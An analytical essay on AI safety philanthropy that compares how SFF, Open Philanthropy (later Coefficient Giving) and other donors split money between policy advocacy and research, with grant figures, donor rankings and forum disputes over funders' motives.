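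ControlAI wants $50 million a year to pursue an international ban on superintelligence. It estimates that this would give it about a 10% chance of success in the next few years, and that $500 million a year would give it about 30%. On these figures, each percentage point costs $5 million a year for the first $50 million and $22.5 million a year after that. So even a donor who accepts the estimates has much more reason to fund the first $50 million than the rest.

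The plan rests on the claim that the main obstacle is ignorance. ControlAI says it has met lawmakers more than 300 times and that most of these lawmakers had never heard anyone explain the risk of extinction. It expects less resistance than on most political issues once lawmakers understand the risk, because hardly anyone wants to die, so it thinks it can win with a tenth of what a major American political campaign can cost. It also believes its method can grow, since an organisation can hire more people to brief lawmakers but can't publish a bestselling book every week.

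ControlAI's *For Strategic Partners* describes a series of incremental steps, starting with officials publicly acknowledging the risk of extinction. ControlAI talks only about extinction and won't build the kind of broad coalition Elmore wants, because it thinks vague dislike of AI leads to weak laws and can do harm.

Forum readers challenged the odds, and one asked what forecasting record would justify trusting such estimates. ControlAI's best evidence is that it briefed 18 members of Congress and more than 90 congressional offices in five months, with about one staff member doing the work. But a treaty requires governments to give up economic and military advantages, and politicians can reassure one visitor and then tell the next the opposite.

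Another reader thought success in raising awareness could itself be dangerous. Elon Musk's fear of AI led to the founding of OpenAI, and governments that come to see AI as immensely powerful may race to build it. ControlAI replied that starting companies is what entrepreneurs do, whereas democracies spread decisions across many people, which should favour caution. This is plausible for legislatures but less so for defence ministries. The history of nuclear weapons gives both sides some evidence, since politicians paid for the bombs and later negotiated limits on them.

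### One donor's ranking

Michael Dickens was writing as a donor, while Green-Lowe, Elmore and ControlAI were all seeking money for their own organisations. In *Where I Am Donating in 2024* (2024), Dickens sees a "disturbingly high probability" that researchers won't solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, before superintelligent AI arrives. Dickens therefore favours advocacy for regulation that would pause or slow AI development.

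Dickens reviewed 28 organisations and named five top candidates: PauseAI US, CAIP, Palisade, MIRI and the AI Safety and Governance Fund. Dickens placed ControlAI and PauseAI Global in the next group, to be funded if more money were available. Dickens would not fund the Centre for Long-Term Resilience or The Future Society, both of which SFF has supported.

Critics worried that a popular movement might escape its founders' control. Dickens replied that private lobbying had already gone in directions its supporters didn't want, so a popular movement was unlikely to do worse. Another objection was that a movement hostile to AI could delay enormous benefits. Dickens answered that a delay would be a loss for people alive today, while extinction would be a loss for every future generation as well. This argument depends on how much weight one gives to people who don't exist yet, and on whether the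 movement would lower the risk of extinction.

The ranking also has a practical problem. Dickens relied on public information and chose not to check drafts with the organisations, partly because contacting 28 of them would have taken a long time. Bourgon then pointed out that MIRI also worked with policymakers, which Dickens had missed. Dickens had also described the Centre for the Governance of AI as focused mainly on alignment research, although it does far more policy work than that. Other readers noted that policy groups often keep their most useful work private. A donor who judges them by what they publish will tend to favour groups that campaign in public, and Dickens's top five may partly reflect this.

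Dickens returned to the subject in a broader review. *AI Safety Landscape and Strategic Gaps* looks for neglected projects both in advocacy to reduce existential risk from AI and in making sure that advanced AI goes well for animals.

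## Why Open Philanthropy funded less advocacy

Open Philanthropy put a much smaller share of its AI money into advocacy than SFF did, although it may have spent more on it in total. The fullest public account of its reasons comes from Luke Muehlhauser, who ran its AI governance team. In a forum post in late 2024, he wrote that his organisation was very unsure how large the risks from AI were, which mattered most, when they might arrive and what would reduce them. So most of its money had gone to developing talent and to "basic knowledge production" rather than advocacy for specific measures. His example of basic knowledge production was Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress. According to Epoch AI's *Funders*, the group does not lobby or make policy recommendations.

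### Doubt about which policies help

This reasoning dates back to late 2020, when Open Philanthropy published *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*. Open Philanthropy worried mainly about "sign uncertainty", or doubt about whether reaching a goal would do good or harm. Stricter AI rules in the United States and Europe might prevent a catastrophe, or they might let countries with lower safety standards take the lead in AI. At the time, Open Philanthropy had no concrete list of policy goals that it thought would help.

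An example in the essay shows how much the risk of harm matters. If a $1 million grant has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise achieves nothing, its expected value is 0.4 × 100 = 40 units, or one unit per $25,000. If it also has a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm, the expected value falls to (0.4 × 100) − (0.2 × 100) = 20 units, or one unit per $50,000. The grant is still twice as likely to help as to harm, but it is worth half as much and may no longer be good enough to fund.

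With the same numbers, this kind of doubt favours research, because a study that identified the harmful grants in advance would let the donor skip them and bring the expected value back up to 40. But the study is useful only if it settles the question in time. Open Philanthropy had been funding AI governance research since about 2016, and Muehlhauser was still giving uncertainty as the reason eight years later. Critics can fairly ask how much more research would be needed to resolve it.

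Research can also do harm. Epoch AI acknowledges that many of its projects may help advance AI, and it built a mathematics benchmark with OpenAI. Open Philanthropy counted a 2017 grant to OpenAI as partly governance spending. If uncertainty about whether lobbying helps or harms is a reason to avoid it, the same uncertainty should count against some of this work, though a bad law probably does more damage than a bad dataset.

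Open Philanthropy never ruled out advocacy. The 2020 essay allowed for "research and advocacy" on goals it had come to believe in, and its opening example was a 1991 law that paid to secure and dismantle Soviet nuclear weapons. The Carnegie and MacArthur foundations had funded a task force on the problem. In work much like lobbying, Carnegie's president arranged for the report's authors to brief two senators, and one author stayed behind to help draft the bill.

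Open Philanthropy's record on housing is a better test of its attitude to advocacy. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger described the organisation as the earliest major funder of the YIMBY movement, which campaigns for more homebuilding. He recalled that many academics already blamed zoning for high housing costs, but almost nobody was pressing policymakers about it. Green-Lowe makes a very similar argument about AI policy. Since Open Philanthropy funded housing campaigners, its caution on AI probably came more from doubt about the policies than from a dislike of advocacy.

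Muehlhauser added that grantees often disagree and sometimes advocate nearly opposite policies. Funding both sides is a reasonable way to improve a debate when the funder doesn't know who is right, but it is less effective for passing laws because each side partly offsets the other's work.

### Other reasons for a refusal

Some groups may do better with another funder. Muehlhauser mentioned certain policy groups outside the United States, which he thought should have local backers, and groups that want to avoid Open Philanthropy's connections to AI companies. This reason is documented only in general terms, and there are exceptions. For example, Open Philanthropy recommended £4 million over three years for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in Britain and offered to match up to £3 million more from other donors.

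In his post, Muehlhauser called Good Ventures one of the most open and flexible AI funders that his organisation advised. After a reader asked about right-of-centre policy work, he added that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for "some kinds of right-of-center AI policy advocacy". He described the boundaries as fuzzy and did not say which kinds he meant.

The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, may be an example. Open Philanthropy's *Foundation for American Innovation AI safety policy advocacy* records a $552,500 grant from June 2023. Good Ventures' *Foundation for American Innovation* (2024) lists a further $423,500 as an "exit grant", a final payment before support ends. Neither gives a reason for ending support, so any link to the think tank's politics is a guess.

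Open Philanthropy may also have thought poorly of particular applicants, but outsiders can only infer this. Muehlhauser warned that people can't tell from a refusal why it was made, and that most of the guesses he had come across were wrong. When Open Philanthropy turned down the Center for AI Policy, it may have doubted the group's staff, its plans or the value of lobbying Congress at all.

A more mundane explanation is a shortage of staff. *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (Hazell, 2026) describes two and a half years on Muehlhauser's team, where Hazell regularly saw proposals that were plausibly good enough get rejected, or wait too long, because there were too few people to evaluate them. The shortage also affected research groups, so it can't by itself explain a preference for research. Hazell also confirmed that funders sometimes have "firm preferences" against work a grantmaker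 would like to support. This was not a huge problem for Hazell in practice, but some others had much more trouble with it.

### How far Good Ventures' limits reach

Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, thought Muehlhauser had understated how much these limits mattered. He estimated that Good Ventures supplied more than 95% of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced. Muehlhauser had acknowledged that other donors turned down most of Open Philanthropy's recommendations. Habryka argued that work Good Ventures won't fund therefore usually goes unfunded, and that founders learn to avoid such work.

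Muehlhauser replied that the 95% figure was wrong, including for his own team. He also said that good right-of-centre projects were scarcer than money for them. His team had searched for years and found only a few it thought worth funding, although other donors had millions, perhaps tens of millions, of dollars available. Good Ventures itself funded a lot of work with Republicans, such as the Horizon fellowships, which place technology experts in government.

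According to Berger's letter, Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion in 2025, including over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures. The total had grown by more than half in a year, and the amount from other donors had more than doubled. That implies other donors gave roughly $100 million of the $670 million directed in 2024, and Good Ventures supplied about 85%. Habryka's estimate is higher partly because it excludes money that the other donors would have given anyway. Habryka also conceded that the share could be substantially lower for AI governance, which Habryka knew less about.

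On the second point, both of them could be right. If founders hear that the biggest donor is not interested in right-of-centre work, fewer will start such groups, and Muehlhauser's team will then find few to recommend. Habryka similarly argued that Open Philanthropy did not know many of the people who could do this work, partly because of its own earlier choices. Muehlhauser replied by inviting Habryka to refer such people to him.

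The limit that Muehlhauser confirmed explains only some of the refusals. The Center for AI Policy and PauseAI US each worked with politicians of both parties, so neither was obviously a right-of-centre advocacy group.

### The charge about Anthropic

Holly Elmore gave a blunter explanation in a forum thread, writing that SFF and the Future of Life Institute had funded PauseAI US, while Open Philanthropy "gave me the runaround" because "they want Anthropic to win". Elmore gave no evidence of this motive in the thread. Another user pointed out that a funder's reasons for refusing a project can range from strong opposition to thinking it fell just short of the bar for funding.

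Open Philanthropy had ties to Anthropic through Moskovitz, who invested in the company's first large funding round in 2021, and Muehlhauser, who sat on its board until 2024. But Tallinn led that funding round, and his money has since gone to groups that want to halt the development of more powerful AI. If both donors had a stake in the company, that can't explain why they funded different things. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspected that both donors' wealth was still heavily exposed to AI.

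Other evidence also counts against Elmore's explanation. Muehlhauser wrote that the leading AI companies were creating "enormous risks to humanity" and needed substantial regulation. He said that groups his organisation had directed money to regularly proposed rules that nearly all of those companies seemed to oppose. He also posted a list of examples of grantees criticising the companies, but later withdrew two because Open Philanthropy had never funded the publication involved. Moskovitz is backing PauseAI Global through SFF's 2026 round.

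Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) announced that the charity would receive some of the gains from the AI investments. This makes personal profit a less likely motive, although a charitable funder can also want its investments to do well.

A weaker version of the charge is harder to dismiss. People who know and trust Anthropic's staff may come to think that a careful company should stay at the frontier, and so sincerely believe that campaigning for a pause does harm. No public evidence shows how much this affected Open Philanthropy's decisions.

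### What Open Philanthropy paid for

Michael Dickens suspected in 2024 that Open Philanthropy didn't want to fund policy groups that prioritized extinction risk or worked against AI companies. The Open Philanthropy employee who had investigated Palisade Research, one of Dickens's five top candidates, then pointed out that Open Philanthropy had recently recommended a grant to the group. Good Ventures' *Palisade Research* (2024) lists that grant as $1,680,000, and Good Ventures' *Palisade Research* (2025) lists another of $1,843,463. Together they exceed the $2.3 million that SFF recommended for Palisade from 2023 to 2025. But Good Ventures describes Palisade's work as studying AI capabilities, so Open Philanthropy may have considered these research grants.

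Other grants were more clearly for advocacy. Open Philanthropy's *Americans for Responsible Innovation general support* describes a two-year, $3 million grant to an "advocacy organization". The organization's sister charity received the same amount for work that includes "issue promotion", according to Open Philanthropy's *Center for Responsible Innovation general support*. In early 2025, Open Philanthropy also listed grants to Global Shield and Good Ancestors Policy for advocacy on global catastrophic risks, including risks other than AI.

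| Group | Open Philanthropy's grants |
|---|---|
| Palisade Research (2024 and 2025) | $3,523,000 |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | $3,000,000 |
| Center for Responsible Innovation | $3,000,000 |
| Global Shield | $2,320,000 |
| Foundation for American Innovation (2023 and 2024) | $976,000 |
| Good Ancestors Policy | $580,000 |
| Total | $13,400,000 |

This total is a minimum, and some of the grants run for more than one year. It is still larger than SFF's narrow count for 2023 to 2025, which is $10.3 million, or $11.6 million with the Initiative Committee's grants.

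As a share of spending, the order is reversed. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the organisation committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. The grants in the table equal less than 3% of those two years' spending. The narrow group's share of SFF's 2024 round was 15%, almost six times as high.

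Think tanks and universities received far more. Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* records one two-year grant of $11.5 million, more than SFF's rounds recommended for the whole narrow group in three years. Open Philanthropy's early 2025 list also includes $5.4 million for Oxford's AI governance initiative and $3 million in general support for the Centre for the Governance of AI. Some of this money supports work close to advocacy. For example, Open Philanthropy gave the Tony Blair Institute $636,000 for AI governance papers, roundtables and policy briefings.

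Tax law doesn't explain the small share, because Open Philanthropy could have paid for more AI lobbying through its own social welfare arm. That arm spent $58.6 million in 2024, according to ProPublica's *Open Philanthropy Action Fund*. Kindora's *Open Philanthropy Action Fund* lists Americans for Responsible Innovation as a recipient, along with California YIMBY, which received almost $3 million.

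### Did the two funders divide the work?

SFF's evaluators may have avoided groups that they expected Open Philanthropy to fund, though the direct evidence is thin. A commenter on a post by Manifund (2026), a charity that lets selected individuals make grants, remembered reading that SFF evaluators were less likely to fund such groups, and thought Zvi Mowshowitz had written this a year or two earlier.

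The S-Process would encourage this without any agreement between the funders. Suppose a group can use $500,000 and a Recommender expects Open Philanthropy to provide the first $300,000. SFF would then be funding only the remaining $200,000 of work, which is less valuable, so the Recommender should start the curve at a lower value. The Recommender would have no such reason to lower the curve for a group that Open Philanthropy has refused. SFF may therefore give a large share to advocacy partly because Open Philanthropy gives a small one, and SFF's share may overstate how much its Recommenders prefer advocacy to research.

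Open Philanthropy and SFF still funded many of the same groups. Israel's ALTER (2025) thanked Open Philanthropy and two SFF Speculators for grants to its AI policy work. Epoch AI lists about $48 million from Coefficient Giving since 2022, $646,000 from SFF in 2026 and a separate $600,000 from Tallinn. SFF also kept funding Palisade after Open Philanthropy made its first grant to the group.

The funders differ more clearly in the size and timing of their grants. Timaeus, an AI safety research group, got $143,000 through Manifund in August 2023 and $455,000 from SFF that autumn. Coefficient Giving followed in 2025 with grants of about $2 million and $1.5 million. According to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, Coefficient Giving made 226 AI safety grants worth about $400 million in 2025, an average of nearly $1.8 million per grant. SFF's average that year was under $400,000 per grantee.

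This pattern can leave a group with no funding. Manifund describes "funder chicken", in which each funder waits for another to pay. A protest group is especially likely to go unfunded if the larger funder doubts its policies and the smaller one prefers other applicants.

### Coefficient Giving since 2025

The funder's call for AI governance proposals, which closed in January 2026, mostly continued the earlier approach. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* named six subject areas, and five of the descriptions began with "developing and vetting" policies or similar work. None mentioned public campaigning, though Coefficient Giving would consider exceptional proposals on other subjects. It usually wanted to start new grantees at $200,000 to $2 million a year and thought other funders should support smaller projects. It then paused the call so that staff could spend more time looking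 for gaps themselves.

Open Philanthropy did show more interest in communications. Klemin (2025), in *Coefficient Giving Newsletter*, advertised a job helping to build the AI governance field's "strategic communications capacity". The hire could lead to grants for media work and public education, but the advertisement didn't commit the funder to paying for protests or lobbying.

In July 2026, Caleb Watney took over US AI policy grants from Muehlhauser. Watney had co-founded the Institute for Progress, a think tank that Coefficient Giving credits with real influence on policy. According to Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026), he wanted philanthropy to ensure there were "well-vetted ideas on the shelf" and thoughtful people to debate them. He was also hiring "policy entrepreneurs", who would presumably try to get some of those ideas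 adopted.

The biggest new grants still went to research. Coefficient Giving expected to commit over $1 billion to AI safety in 2026. The examples it chose in September included $160 million for the new alignment research organisation Resolution, more than $70 million for Redwood Research and $68 million for Epoch AI, but no grant to a campaign group.

Vael Gates, who founded the campaign group Humans in Control, wrote in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* (2026) that grassroots groups, both charities and social welfare organisations, were "very underfunded" compared with the rest of AI safety. Gates wrote that they needed more money within weeks because there was probably little time left to slow AI down.
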